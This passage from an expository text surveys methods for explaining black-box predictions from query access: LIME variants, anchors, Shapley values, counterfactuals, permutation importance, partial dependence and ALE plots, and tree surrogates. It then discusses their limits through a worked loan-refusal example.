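Other fixes to LIME replace its linear surrogate. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) uses a neural decision tree. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) introduces a non-linear version called HF-LIME and compares it with LIME and LEMON, another LIME variant. HF-LIME imitated the black box more closely than either for every dataset and classifier tested, and its errors varied less.

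A flexible surrogate can capture interactions that a linear one misses, but it is harder to read. One extra term makes the surrogate exact for "not bad", but a model with a term for every combination of ten words would have 1,024 terms. Greater stability doesn't guarantee a better explanation, since a method that returned the same chart for every input would be perfectly stable.

### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, developed the if-then rules that they had first proposed in 2016. An anchor is a rule that the input satisfies and that is nearly enough by itself to fix the prediction, whatever the other features are. The precision of a rule *A* is the share of altered copies satisfying *A* that get the same prediction as the original:

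precision(*A*) = P(*f*(*z*) = *f*(*x*), given that *z* satisfies *A*)

Ribeiro and colleagues required a rule to have a precision of at least 95%. Among the rules that meet this threshold, the method searches for the one with the highest coverage, which is the share of all altered copies that satisfy the rule.

Suppose the toy sentiment model labels a sentence positive only if its score is above 0.5, and "not" and "bad" each appear in half of the copies. The rule "contains 'not'" has a precision of 50%, because the label is positive only if "bad" also appears. The rule "contains 'not' and 'bad'" has a precision of 100% and a coverage of 25%, so it is the anchor. It shows that the label depends on the two words together, which the linear surrogate could not show.

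There are too many possible rules to check them all, so the search starts with an empty rule and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten most promising candidates at each step. It estimates their precision by querying the black box and concentrates the queries on candidates that are hard to tell apart. Because precision is estimated, the method guarantees 95% precision only with high probability. For text, the method replaces the missing words in each copy with words of the same part of speech, so the copies still look like sentences.

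On loan data from the website Lending Club, one anchor for a model with 400 trees was "a FICO score of 649 or below", which led the model to predict "bad loan". For Maria's points table, an anchor would be "at least two late payments and debts above 40% of income". An applicant who meets both conditions gets at least 45 points, even with an old account, so the bank always refuses. Maria would know exactly which other applicants the anchor covers, but not that one fewer late payment would have got her the loan.

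The researchers first compared anchors with LIME using simulated users, who tried to predict a model's output on new cases from a single explanation. Across three tabular datasets and three types of model, anchors gave the right prediction for 93% to 100% of the cases they applied to, while LIME's linear model, applied to every case, was right for 66% to 81%. But each anchor applied to only 1% to 29% of cases. On one dataset, ten well-chosen anchors together covered about half of the cases.

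They then ran a study with 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students saw one or two explanations and predicted what the model would do with new cases, or answered "I don't know". Two tasks used tabular data on income and re-arrest, and the other two used a model that answers questions about a picture.

| Task and number of explanations | Precision with LIME | Cases answered with LIME | Precision with anchors | Cases answered with anchors |
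|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, one | 68.3% | 89.2% | 100.0% | 43.1% |
| Income, two | 89.9% | 78.5% | 87.4% | 62.3% |
| Re-arrest, one | 98.1% | 55.4% | 97.8% | 24.6% |
| Re-arrest, two | 72.9% | 63.1% | 95.8% | 45.4% |
| First picture | 57.5% | 71.5% | 93.0% | 31.9% |
| Second picture | 76.3% | 54.2% | 98.9% | 27.3% |

Students were much more precise with anchors in four of the six comparisons and about equally precise in the other two. They also answered faster, and 21 of the 26 preferred anchors. On the first picture, they were less precise with LIME than they had been with no explanation (61.5%).

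However, students with anchors answered fewer questions. With one explanation on the income task, they got about 43 of every 100 cases right and none wrong, while students with LIME got about 61 right and 28 wrong. Anchors are better if a wrong belief about the model would do serious harm, but they leave people unable to answer for most cases. The groups were small, which may be why a second LIME explanation appeared to lower precision on the re-arrest task by 25 points.

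Anchors still depend on how the method generates its copies, and two anchors with opposite predictions can apply to the same case. The Alan Turing Institute notes that the method has to divide continuous features into bins, needs many queries and sometimes finds no suitable rule. Anchors are also less informative for borderline cases. For one man whom the income model gave a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000, the anchor repeated nine of his twelve recorded attributes, which showed that his case was close to the boundary but little else about the model. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that a linear LIME explanation may be more useful for such a case, although readers may still apply it to people it doesn't fit.

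## What else can be learned from a model's outputs alone?

LIME and anchors explain single predictions, but someone who can query a model can also answer other questions. Maria may want to know how much each fact about her contributed to her score, or what would have got her the loan. The bank may want to know which features its forest depends on across all applicants, how the score changes as debts rise, or whether a small tree could imitate the whole forest. Each question has its own method, and some methods also need data that an outsider may not have, such as the true outcomes of past loans.

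### How much did each feature contribute?

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley proposed a fair way for players who earn money together to divide it. The same rule can explain a prediction by dividing it among the features as if they were the players. Štrumbelj and Kononenko's 2010 method computes these shares, called Shapley values, by hiding every possible subset of features. The best-known version is SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017).

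To compute Shapley values, start with every feature absent, add the features one at a time and record how much each addition changes the output. Then repeat this for every other order and average the changes. In the toy sentiment model, the score is 0.5 with neither "not" nor "bad", 0.5 with only "not", 0.1 with only "bad" and 0.9 with both. Two words can arrive in two orders:

| Order | Change from adding "not" | Change from adding "bad" |
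|---|---|---|
| "not" first | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 |
| "bad" first | 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.8 | 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0 |

The two shares add up to 0.4, which is the full sentence's score of 0.9 minus the baseline of 0.5. As in the LIME explanation with equal weights, "bad" gets 0 because its two opposite effects cancel out.

For a model with *M* features, the formula is

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! × (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

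The sum runs over every set *S* of features that excludes feature *i*. *v*(*S*) is the model's output when only the features in *S* are present. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

Lundberg and Lee showed that, among explanations that give each feature a single number, its share, and add the shares up, only Shapley values meet all three of the following conditions. Local accuracy requires the baseline and the shares to add up to the model's prediction. Missingness requires a feature absent from the original input to have a share of zero. Consistency requires that a feature's share not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever other features are present.

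LIME breaks the first condition in the toy example, since with equal weights its surrogate predicts 0.70 for the full sentence instead of 0.9.

These conditions don't show that one number per feature is a good description. Lundberg and Lee compared SHAP with the way people divide up credit. In one test, Mechanical Turk workers explained a sickness score that was 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both and 0 for a patient with neither. If a patient has both symptoms, the first one added contributes 5 and the second contributes −3, so each symptom's Shapley value is the average, 1. The workers' answers matched SHAP much better than the other methods tested. But a patient with both symptoms who saw +1 next to "cough" could easily conclude that removing the cough would lower the score, when it would raise it from 2 to 5.

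### What does it mean for a feature to be absent?

Like LIME, a method that computes Shapley values has to fill the gap when it removes a figure from a loan application.

In SHAP's definition, *v*(*S*) is the model's average output over cases that share the features in *S*. If *S* contains only Maria's two late payments, the average should be over other people with two late payments. When *S* contains more features, few or no past borrowers match, so Lundberg and Lee suggest treating the features as independent and filling in the missing ones with values from random past borrowers. A cruder shortcut replaces each missing feature with its average value, which also assumes that the model is linear. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that Kernel SHAP, the usual query-only version, averages over a fixed reference by default and therefore also assumes independence.

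The choice can change the answer even for two words:

| What happens to an absent word | Baseline | Share of "not" | Share of "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The method deletes it | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| The method includes it at random, half of the time | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| The method looks at matching sentences, in a collection where half contain both words and half contain neither | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

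In the second row, for example, if we know only that "not" is present, the output is 0.7, the average of 0.9 and 0.5. In the third row, each word is present only when the other is, so whichever comes first gets all the credit.

All three rows explain the same prediction of the same model, and the model does not determine which is right. The person asking has to decide what to compare the prediction with. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) sorts the variants of Shapley values by how they represent an absent feature. One variant fills in absent features using only cases that received a particular output. If the consumer group used approved applicants, Maria's shares would show what set her apart from people who got the loan.

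The baseline matters even for the points table. Suppose past borrowers averaged 10 points for late payments, 5 for debts and −4 for account age, 11 in total. With random past borrowers as the reference, each of Maria's Shapley values equals her points for that factor minus the average, because the table adds its points. She gets +30 for late payments, +10 for debts and −6 for account age, which takes her from 11 to 45. The 30 is how much worse her late payments made her score than the average borrower's would have. With no late payments, she would have had 40 points fewer.

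### Fewer queries, and error bars

An exact calculation needs the model's output for every combination of present and absent features, and *M* features have 2^*M* combinations. Maria's three features have eight, but twenty features have more than a million. If the method fills in the absent features with values from each of 100 past borrowers, explaining one prediction takes over 100 million queries.

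The oldest shortcut is to try only a random sample of the orders. Its error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so halving the error takes four times as many queries.

Kernel SHAP uses a weighted linear regression, as LIME does, but Lundberg and Lee derived the weights instead of choosing them by feel. A copy with |*z*| of the *M* features present gets the weight

(*M* − 1) / [ (number of ways to choose |*z*| features from *M*) × |*z*| × (*M* − |*z*|) ]

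With ten features, a copy that keeps one or nine of them has a weight of 0.1, while a copy that keeps five has about 0.0014. LIME would give a copy with only one feature very little weight, because it is far from the original. The copies with all features and with none get infinite weight, which forces the surrogate to match both outputs exactly. In the toy example, this fixes the baseline at 0.5 and the sum of the shares at 0.4. The best fit to the two remaining copies is then 0.4 for "not" and 0 for "bad", the same as before.

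When Lundberg and Lee explained one prediction from each of two decision trees, repeating every estimate 200 times, Kernel SHAP needed fewer queries than random orders for similar accuracy. Researchers have since reduced the number further. In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) query a sample of combinations and train a tree-based model to predict the output from the list of features present. They calculate that model's Shapley values without any more queries, then use the sampled combinations to estimate and correct the error in those values. Across eight datasets, the error was up to 6.5 times lower than Kernel SHAP's. But the tree-based model needs enough data to learn from, and Kernel SHAP did better with very few queries.

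All of these methods choose which combinations to try without using the outputs so far. ShaplEIG and its faster successor, which Rundel, Witter and colleagues present in *ShapleyOG* (2026), choose each new query based on the earlier ones. They use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the output for untried combinations and gives a margin of error for each prediction. They then query the combination that should most reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values.

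ShapleyOG queries combinations in opposite pairs, because Shapley values depend only on the difference between the two outputs in each pair. For "not bad", the model outputs 0.9 with both words and 0.5 with neither, a difference of 0.4. It outputs 0.5 with only "not" and 0.1 with only "bad", also a difference of 0.4. The share of "not" is half the sum of these differences, or 0.4. The share of "bad" is half the first difference minus half the second, or 0.

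Rundel and colleagues found that ShapleyOG was about as accurate as ShaplEIG but spent up to 1,634 times less computing time on choosing queries and fitting the Gaussian process. The time spent on these steps is worthwhile only if the queries are slow. For the same total time, ShapleyOG beat methods with a fixed query plan when each query took at least a tenth of a second and a few thousand queries were enough.

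The Gaussian process also puts an error bar on each Shapley value. Molnar and colleagues listed missing error bars as an open problem in 2020, both for Shapley values and for the permutation method described below. ShapleyOG's error bars reflect only the uncertainty from feature combinations that nobody has queried. They don't reflect how the values would change if absent features were filled in another way, or if the bank had trained the forest on other loans.

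*Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) gives confidence intervals for the average size of a feature's SHAP values across a population. It treats that average as a property of the process that produced the data, not of one trained model. The bank could use such an interval when deciding which features are worth collecting, but Maria couldn't use it to judge how reliable her own chart is.

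### What would have changed the outcome?

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have led to a different prediction. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of an applicant who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 and would have got it with £45,000. They want explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time, and argue that none of this requires knowing how the model works inside. For instance, an applicant who earns £45,000 would see that the bank had the wrong figure.

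They treat the explanation as a search. Training a model means holding the data fixed and adjusting the model, whereas this search holds the model fixed and adjusts the input *x′* to minimise

*λ* × (*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

Here *y′* is the output the person wants and *d* measures how far *x′* is from the original input *x*. The search starts with a small *λ* and increases it until the output is close enough to *y′*. The search can get stuck on a poor answer, so Wachter and colleagues ran it from several random starting points and kept the best result.

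They recommend measuring distance by

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = Σ |*xₖ* − *x′ₖ*| / MAD*ₖ*

MAD*ₖ*, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of feature *k* from its median. Dividing by it puts late payments and debts on a common scale. Summing absolute rather than squared differences favours answers that change only a few features.

Maria would have got the loan with one fewer late payment, or with debts of 40% of her income instead of 50%, which would have brought her down to 30 points. Suppose the median absolute deviation is one late payment and 12 percentage points of debt. The distances are then 1 for the late payment and 10/12 = 0.83 for the debts, so the search returns the debts. If debts varied less, with a deviation of 8 points, the distance would be 1.25 and the search would return the late payment. (If more than half of all borrowers had no late payments, the deviation would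 be zero and the formula would need a fix.)

Maria can pay off debts but cannot undo a late payment, so the nearest counterfactual isn't always the most useful. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several and considering which facts a person can change. Each counterfactual also holds only if everything else stays the same. If Maria paid down her debts but closed her twelve-year-old account, and her other accounts were all less than ten years old, she would have exactly 40 points and the bank would refuse her again.

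Wachter and colleagues tested the search on a small neural network with 941 weights that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. For each of five students, they searched for changes that would produce an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, and with race limited to the two values in the data, the search returned an earlier grade average of −1.6 for a student who had 3.7. With the recommended distance, it did not change earlier grades. It changed only the exam score for the three white students, but changed the exam score and race for the two black students.

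The counterfactuals that changed race show that the network's predictions depended on it. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged isn't evidence that race had no effect, since it describes only one way to change the result. The network used race for the white students too, even though race didn't appear in their explanations.

Despite their paper's title, Wachter and colleagues used an optimiser that relies on the model's gradients, which query access doesn't provide. Someone with only query access has to try candidates or estimate the gradients from many outputs, and no fixed number of queries guarantees finding the nearest answer. The search is harder if the bank returns only "refused" or "approved", because most small changes don't change the output.

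### What does the model rely on overall?

Permutation importance measures how much worse a model predicts when one feature becomes useless. Leo Breiman introduced it for random forests in 2001. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define a version for any model, which they call model reliance:

reliance = (average loss after shuffling the feature) / (average loss before)

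To compute the forest's reliance on late payments, the bank shuffles that column in its 2,000 held-back loans, so that each applicant gets someone else's number. It then runs the altered applications through the forest and compares the predictions with the true outcomes. The forest is wrong on 15% of the original applications. If it is wrong on 30% of the shuffled ones, its reliance on late payments is 30/15, or 2. A value of 1 means that shuffling makes no difference. The value can fall below 1 if the model has a relationship backwards, because the shuffled numbers then cause fewer errors than the real ones.

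Shuffling the late-payments column once takes 2,000 queries, but the result depends partly on how the values happen to be shuffled. Fisher and colleagues instead pair every applicant's late payments with every other applicant's remaining features and outcome. For 2,000 loans this takes about four million queries. A faster version splits the loans into two halves and swaps the late-payments column between them, which takes 2,000 queries. Both versions give unbiased estimates of the loss after shuffling, with error bounds from standard statistical theory.

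The consumer group couldn't do any of this with query access alone, because the calculation also requires data on who repaid. The group could measure how much the forest's predictions change after shuffling a feature, but that wouldn't show whether the feature makes the predictions more accurate.

A reliance of 2 doesn't mean that the forest's errors would double if the bank stopped recording late payments. The bank would train a new forest, which might get much of the same information from debts. Fisher and colleagues distinguish reliance from the change in error after retraining, because that change describes the training algorithm more than either model. Another forest with the same accuracy could also have a very different reliance on late payments.

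### How does the output move with one feature?

Permutation importance doesn't show whether higher debts raise or lower the score. A partial dependence plot, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, does. To draw one for debts, the bank sets every past borrower's debts to 10% of income, leaves their other features alone and averages the forest's scores. It does the same for 20%, 30% and so on, then connects the averages. For feature *j* at the value *x*, the height of the curve is

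PD(*x*) = (1/*n*) × Σ *f*(*x*, other features of borrower *i*)

With *K* points on the curve and *n* borrowers, the plot takes *K* × *n* queries.

An average can hide opposite effects. If the four versions of the "not bad" sentence are equally common, the average score is 0.5 with "bad" and 0.5 without it, so the plot for "bad" is flat. Shuffling the word between sentences would still change many predictions. A plot with one curve per sentence would show the interaction, because the curves would rise for sentences with "not" and fall for the rest.

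A partial dependence plot also uses combinations of features that may never occur together, such as heavy debts and a tiny income for a person who has never borrowed. Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, shows how much this can distort the plot. He generated 200 cases in which two features were nearly equal and the outcome was *x*₁ + *x*₂², then fitted a decision tree with 100 end points. The data included no cases with a low *x*₁ and a high *x*₂, and the tree's predictions there were far too high. Because the partial dependence plots included those predictions, both curves were wrong.

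Averaging only over real cases with roughly the right value of *x*₁ avoids the impossible combinations, but the curve for *x*₁ then mixes the effects of *x*₁ and *x*₂, because cases with a high *x*₁ also have a high *x*₂.

Apley's solution is the accumulated local effects plot, or ALE plot. To draw one for debts, the bank would:

1. Divide the range of debts into bins.
2. Take the borrowers in each bin and query the forest twice for each of them, with debts set to the upper edge of the bin and then to the lower edge.
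3. Average the differences within each bin.
4. Add up these averages from the lowest bin to the highest, and shift the whole curve so that its average is zero.

As a formula, before the shift,

ALE(*x*) = Σ over bins up to *x* of the average of [ *f*(upper edge, other features) − *f*(lower edge, other features) ]

Each borrower's debts change only a little, so the altered applications stay close to real ones. The other features are the same in both queries, so any part of the score that depends only on those features cancels out. For the points table, the curve is flat except for a rise of 15 in the bin that contains 40%. A partial dependence plot has the same shape, because both methods recover the right curves when a model only adds up separate effects.

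In Apley's example, the ALE plots were close to the true effects. When he repeated the test with neural networks trained on 50 new datasets, the ALE plots were close every time, while many of the partial dependence plots were too inaccurate to be of much use.

ALE plots also need fewer queries than partial dependence plots. An ALE plot takes 2*n* queries, regardless of the number of bins. For an income dataset of 30,162 people that Apley used, that is about 60,000 queries, compared with 1.5 million for a partial dependence plot with 50 points.

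Partial dependence and ALE plots can disagree when features interact. If the model is *x*₁ × *x*₂ and the features are positively correlated, the partial dependence plot for *x*₁ is flat and the ALE plot is U-shaped. Apley thinks the choice between them matters little in this case, because neither curve should be read without a plot of the two features together. An ALE plot for a pair of features takes 4*n* queries.

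### Can a small tree imitate the whole model?

To build a global surrogate for a neural network, Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN algorithm of 1996 begins by replacing the true outcomes in the training data with the network's predictions. It then grows the tree wherever it expects to gain the most fidelity. Each end point of the unfinished tree gets the priority

(share of cases that reach it) × (1 − fidelity there)

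An ordinary tree algorithm has less data after every split. TREPAN can generate any number of cases that satisfy the conditions along a branch and have the network label them. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 cases before each split. The heart-disease data left only about 270 patients for training, so TREPAN generated most of the cases it used there. It stops dividing a branch once it is very likely that nearly all the cases there belong to one class, and it stops growing the tree when the tree reaches its size limit.

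A single split can contain several conditions, so counting only the splits understates a tree's complexity. For the bank, a split might be "at least two of these are true: a late payment, debts above 40% of income, no account older than ten years". The following table also gives the number of conditions, averaged over repeated runs, and compares the trees with those that C4.5, a standard algorithm, learned directly from the true outcomes.

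| Dataset | TREPAN's fidelity | TREPAN's splits | TREPAN's conditions | C4.5's splits (one condition each) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 94.1% | 11.8 | 20.8 | 17.5 |
| DNA promoters | 85.7% | 9.2 | 23.8 | 11.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 92.4% | 10.0 | 36.0 | 155.0 |
| Congressional votes | 95.9% | 11.2 | 20.8 | 20.1 |

On three of the datasets, TREPAN's trees had either slightly more conditions than C4.5's or about twice as many, but on protein-coding DNA they had less than a quarter as many. A tree with ten splits is small enough to read, but on the promoter data it disagreed with the network in one case out of seven, which is worse than the one in ten that already worries Rudin. TREPAN also draws the features of its made-up cases mostly independently of one another, so it can use splits to imitate the network's behaviour in cases that never arise.

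Later methods also used a single tree. *Single Tree Approximation* extends TREPAN with four ways of choosing splits, to keep the tree compact. Another method imitates a group of neural networks using genetic programming, which repeatedly varies and selects candidate trees.

A surrogate that predicts a black box's outputs well may rely on different features. To allow for this in their study of COMPAS, the secret risk score, Fisher and colleagues considered every model in a broad class that predicted the scores well, in effect a Rashomon set of surrogates. They had people's recorded scores but couldn't submit new cases. They calculated the lowest and highest reliance on race and sex among these models, and concluded that race, sex and their potential proxies were probably not the dominant factors in the score. This conclusion holds only if at least one of the good surrogates relies on those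 features as much as COMPAS does, which nobody can check without the formula.

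## How far can an explanation built from outside be trusted?

### Simpler than the model, so wrong somewhere

Rudin argues that explanations "must be wrong", because if a surrogate agreed with the black box on every input, the bank could use the surrogate instead. A surrogate that is simpler than a model the bank still needs must therefore differ from it on some inputs.

The argument applies to surrogates, but not to every statement about a model. Suppose the consumer group resubmits Maria's application with debts of 40% of her income and the forest approves it. It is then true that the forest would have approved her with those debts. However, a surrogate also describes what the forest does with applications that nobody has submitted.

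How much the errors matter depends on where they fall. Suppose the forest refuses 150 of 1,000 applicants, and a surrogate agrees with it on 900 of the 1,000. Of the 100 disagreements, 60 are applicants the forest refuses and the surrogate approves, and 40 are the reverse. The surrogate's fidelity is then 95% for approved applicants but only 60% for refused ones, who are the people most likely to want an explanation. A surrogate that approved everyone would have 85% fidelity overall but couldn't explain any refusals.

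However, anyone with query access can measure these errors. By testing the surrogate on 1,000 new applications, the group can estimate its overall fidelity to within about two percentage points, and it can report the figure for refusals separately. The group can also check Maria's own case with one query. If the surrogate would have approved her, it doesn't explain her refusal. Rudin's worry that nobody can tell which explanations are wrong therefore applies to Maria if she receives only the explanation, but it applies less to someone who can query the model.

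A surrogate can match a black box's predictions while relying on different variables. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores and claimed that COMPAS depended on race, even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. If the true score rises steeply for very young defendants, a model that is linear in age will underestimate their scores. If one racial group is younger on average, adding race to the surrogate can correct part of this error, even if COMPAS doesn't use race. High fidelity on real defendants wouldn't show whether COMPAS used race, and ProPublica couldn't submit invented defendants to test it.

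A summary can still be useful if people read it as a summary. The bank can check the forest's outputs to confirm that it refuses most applicants with two late payments, and that may be all a manager needs to know. The bank would need better evidence to say that the forest refused Maria because of her late payments.

### Queries about people who don't exist

LIME, SHAP, permutation importance and partial dependence plots change some features while leaving others alone. If the features are correlated, this can produce combinations of values that no real person has. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a medical model that uses both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column would test the model on pregnant men.

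Two features are enough to show the damage. Suppose half of a bank's applicants have debts of 20% of income and repayments of 4%, and the other half have debts of 60% and repayments of 12%. The risk of default is 10% in the first group and 30% in the second. Here are two models:

- Model A: risk = 0.5 × debts
- Model B: risk = 10 × repayments − 1.5 × debts

Models A and B both predict a risk of 10% for the first group and 30% for the second, so no test on real applicants can distinguish them. But shuffling the repayments among applicants gives half of them a combination of debts and repayments that never occurs. For debts of 60% and repayments of 4%, model A predicts a risk of 30% and model B predicts −50%. For debts of 20% and repayments of 12%, model A predicts 10% and model B predicts 90%.

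Now take an applicant with high debts and divide the difference between her 30% risk and the average of 20% into Shapley values:

| Model, and how the method fills in an absent feature | Share of debts | Share of repayments |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, from random applicants | +10 points | 0 |
| Model B, from random applicants | −30 points | +40 points |
| Either model, from matching applicants only | +5 points | +5 points |

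The second row describes model B's formula correctly, but it is a poor guide to how the bank treats its customers, because two of the four predictions it is based on are for people who don't exist.

Hooker and Mentch showed that this also happens with models people use in practice. They simulated 2,000 cases with ten features and an outcome that was a weighted sum of them plus a little noise. Features 1 to 5 all had a weight of 1. When the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for random forests, neural networks and linear regression. When they gave features 1 and 2 a correlation of 0.9, the ranking stayed correct for linear regression. For forests and neural networks, however, permutation importance ranked both features above features 3, 4 and 5, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2.

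A second simulation shows why forests can make an irrelevant feature look important. The outcome depended only on feature 1, but feature 2 was closely correlated with it, so no training cases combined a low value of one with a high value of the other. For such a combination, each tree predicts from real cases at either the low end or the high end, depending on which feature it split on. The forest's prediction there changes with feature 2, which makes feature 2 look important. Neural networks fail differently, because their predictions become erratic far from the data.

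Explanations of a linear regression can be unreliable too. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted a linear regression with terms for every pair of features to the Boston housing data, where the average house value is about 22.5. It predicted new cases better than their neural network or random forest. For one house with a predicted value of 6.0, SHAP attributed 448 to the property tax rate. To calculate that figure, SHAP queried the model on altered versions of the house, including one with a predicted value of −1000. Their random forest was much less affected, because a forest's predictions are averages of outcomes in its training data.

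One remedy is to change a feature only to values that are plausible given the others. Borgonovo and colleagues predict each feature from the rest, shuffle only the part they couldn't predict, and rescale the data so that no value leaves its original range. They prove that the new cases follow the same distribution as the real ones if the dependence between features has a particular form, called a Gaussian copula. In the housing regression, this method reduced the importance of a zoning feature from about 220 to 0.72. A second method, with the same guarantee under the same condition, reduced it only to 54, so the choice of method mattered a great deal. The guarantee evidently did not hold for these data.

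Such methods need a model of how the features depend on one another, which someone with only query access doesn't have. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) notes that Shapley values require such a model for every subset of features. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) points out that with many features, even a restricted shuffle may have to create cases unlike those in the data, because too few cases match closely.

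The choice of applicants also changes what the answers mean. In the table, using matching applicants gives repayments 5 points in model A, even though that model doesn't use repayments. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) reports that some researchers now prefer the independent version for this reason, since it always gives an unused feature zero. An auditor who used matching applicants could accuse a lender of using a column that its model doesn't use, while one who used random applicants could clear a lender whose model relied on a close proxy for that column.

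Restricted permutation has a similar drawback because it measures only what a feature adds to the others. In the ten-feature simulation, the true importance of feature 1 by this measure falls by 80% when its correlation with feature 2 rises from 0 to 0.9, although its weight in the formula is still 1.

Hooker and Mentch also consider dropping a feature and retraining the model, which avoids impossible cases but requires the training data. In the debts example, the bank could drop either feature without losing any accuracy, so both would get an importance of zero, even though dropping both would leave the bank with nothing to base its predictions on. Hooker and Mentch therefore recommend removing correlated features together as well as one by one.

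People may not prefer explanations built from more realistic cases. The analysts studied in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* thought the clearest variant of Shapley values was the one that treats every absent feature as independent, even though it produces the most unrealistic cases.

### When two methods give different answers

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method for the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Almost all said they wouldn't compare the numbers directly, since a LIME coefficient and a Shapley value measure different things. But they expected the methods to agree on which features mattered most, how those features ranked, and whether each one raised or lowered the prediction.

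The researchers turned these expectations into six measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top *k* features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement is the share that also have the same rank in both. If LIME ranks Maria's late payments first and her debts second, and SHAP reverses them, feature agreement for the top two is 100% and rank agreement is zero.

They then compared six methods on four datasets. LIME and Kernel SHAP only need to query the model, while the other four use its gradients. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, which has seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in roughly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods generally disagreed more on the German credit data, which has twenty features. On news articles, rank agreement among the top eleven words was below 10% for most pairs. But on photographs,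 LIME and Kernel SHAP shared 95% of their top image patches and gave 85% the same rank.

In this last result, the two query-only methods agreed when they used the same patches, while the gradient methods scored individual pixels and often had almost nothing in common. The amount of disagreement depends on the data, the model and the size of the parts being scored, so a single number can't describe it for the whole field.

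Two explanation methods can also be unreliable in different ways. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared SHAP and LIME before and after sorting numerical values into bins. LIME's explanations varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much as SHAP's between repeat runs on the same input. But binning changed SHAP's explanations 3 to 14 times as much as LIME's, although the paper warns that part of this gap may come from how it measured the change.

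*Local Additive Feature Attribution* offers the best defence. Each method answers a different question about the model, so it usually makes no sense to ask which method is correct until someone has chosen the question. The survey therefore recommends that researchers report their assumptions with each attribution, such as the reference cases and how the method fills in absent features. The debts example supports the survey's view, since −30 and +5 are both correct answers for model B.

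In practice, few people choose in this way. When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86% of the answers the practitioners either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know what to do. They preferred Kernel SHAP in two-thirds of the disagreements that involved it. A bank that has to justify a refusal could try several methods and show Maria the explanation that suits the bank best. A developer can even build a model whose outside explanations look innocent when its behaviour is not.

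Even when explanation methods agree, they can all be wrong, for instance if they share a bad way of hiding features, as *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026) points out. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more. Such a model may be easier to explain, but someone would still have to check that the explanations are right.

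When the bank retrains its model, the explanation can change even if the explanation method stays the same. If two features carry nearly the same information, which one the new model relies on is a matter of chance. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, argue that no method can rank such features in a way that is faithful to each model, stable across retraining and free of ties. If one model relies on income and an equally good one relies on debts, a ranking that is faithful to both has to change. They found rankings that changed with the random seed in 68% of 77 public datasets, though the paper is a preprint by independent researchers and the figure needs confirmation. They suggest averaging the SHAP values of at least 25 retrained models and reporting ties. That average describes what the models have in common, so it may not explain why the one model the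 bank used refused Maria.

### What attributions cannot tell, even in principle

Suppose an applicant has debts of 50% of income and a score of 40, just high enough for a refusal. She wants to know whether paying off some debts would help. The reference applicant has debts of 20% of income and a score of 10, and the two applications are otherwise identical. SHAP attributes the whole difference between the scores, +30, to her debts.

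Two different models could have produced this attribution, and cutting her debts to 45% would help her under one but hurt her under the other. In the first, the score rises by one point for each percentage point of debts, so the cut would bring her down to 35 points and get her the loan. In the second, the score rises from 10 to 50 as debts go from 20% to 40%, then falls by one point for each further percentage point, so the cut would raise her score to 45.

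Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem is general for methods with two properties:

- **Completeness:** this is another name for local accuracy, so the baseline and the shares add up to the prediction.
- **Linearity:** if a model only adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature's share is the one it would get if its function were the whole model.

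SHAP and integrated gradients have both. The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the person's value, and that some of the reference cases lie outside the range that the question is about. Finally, it assumes that the hypothesis space is rich enough to contain models that behave in any way of interest near the person and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

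Now pick any two behaviours that the model might have near the person, such as a score that rises with debts and one that falls. Someone looks at the attribution and guesses which is true. Let the specificity be the guaranteed chance of guessing right when the first behaviour is true, and the sensitivity the guaranteed chance when the second is true. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

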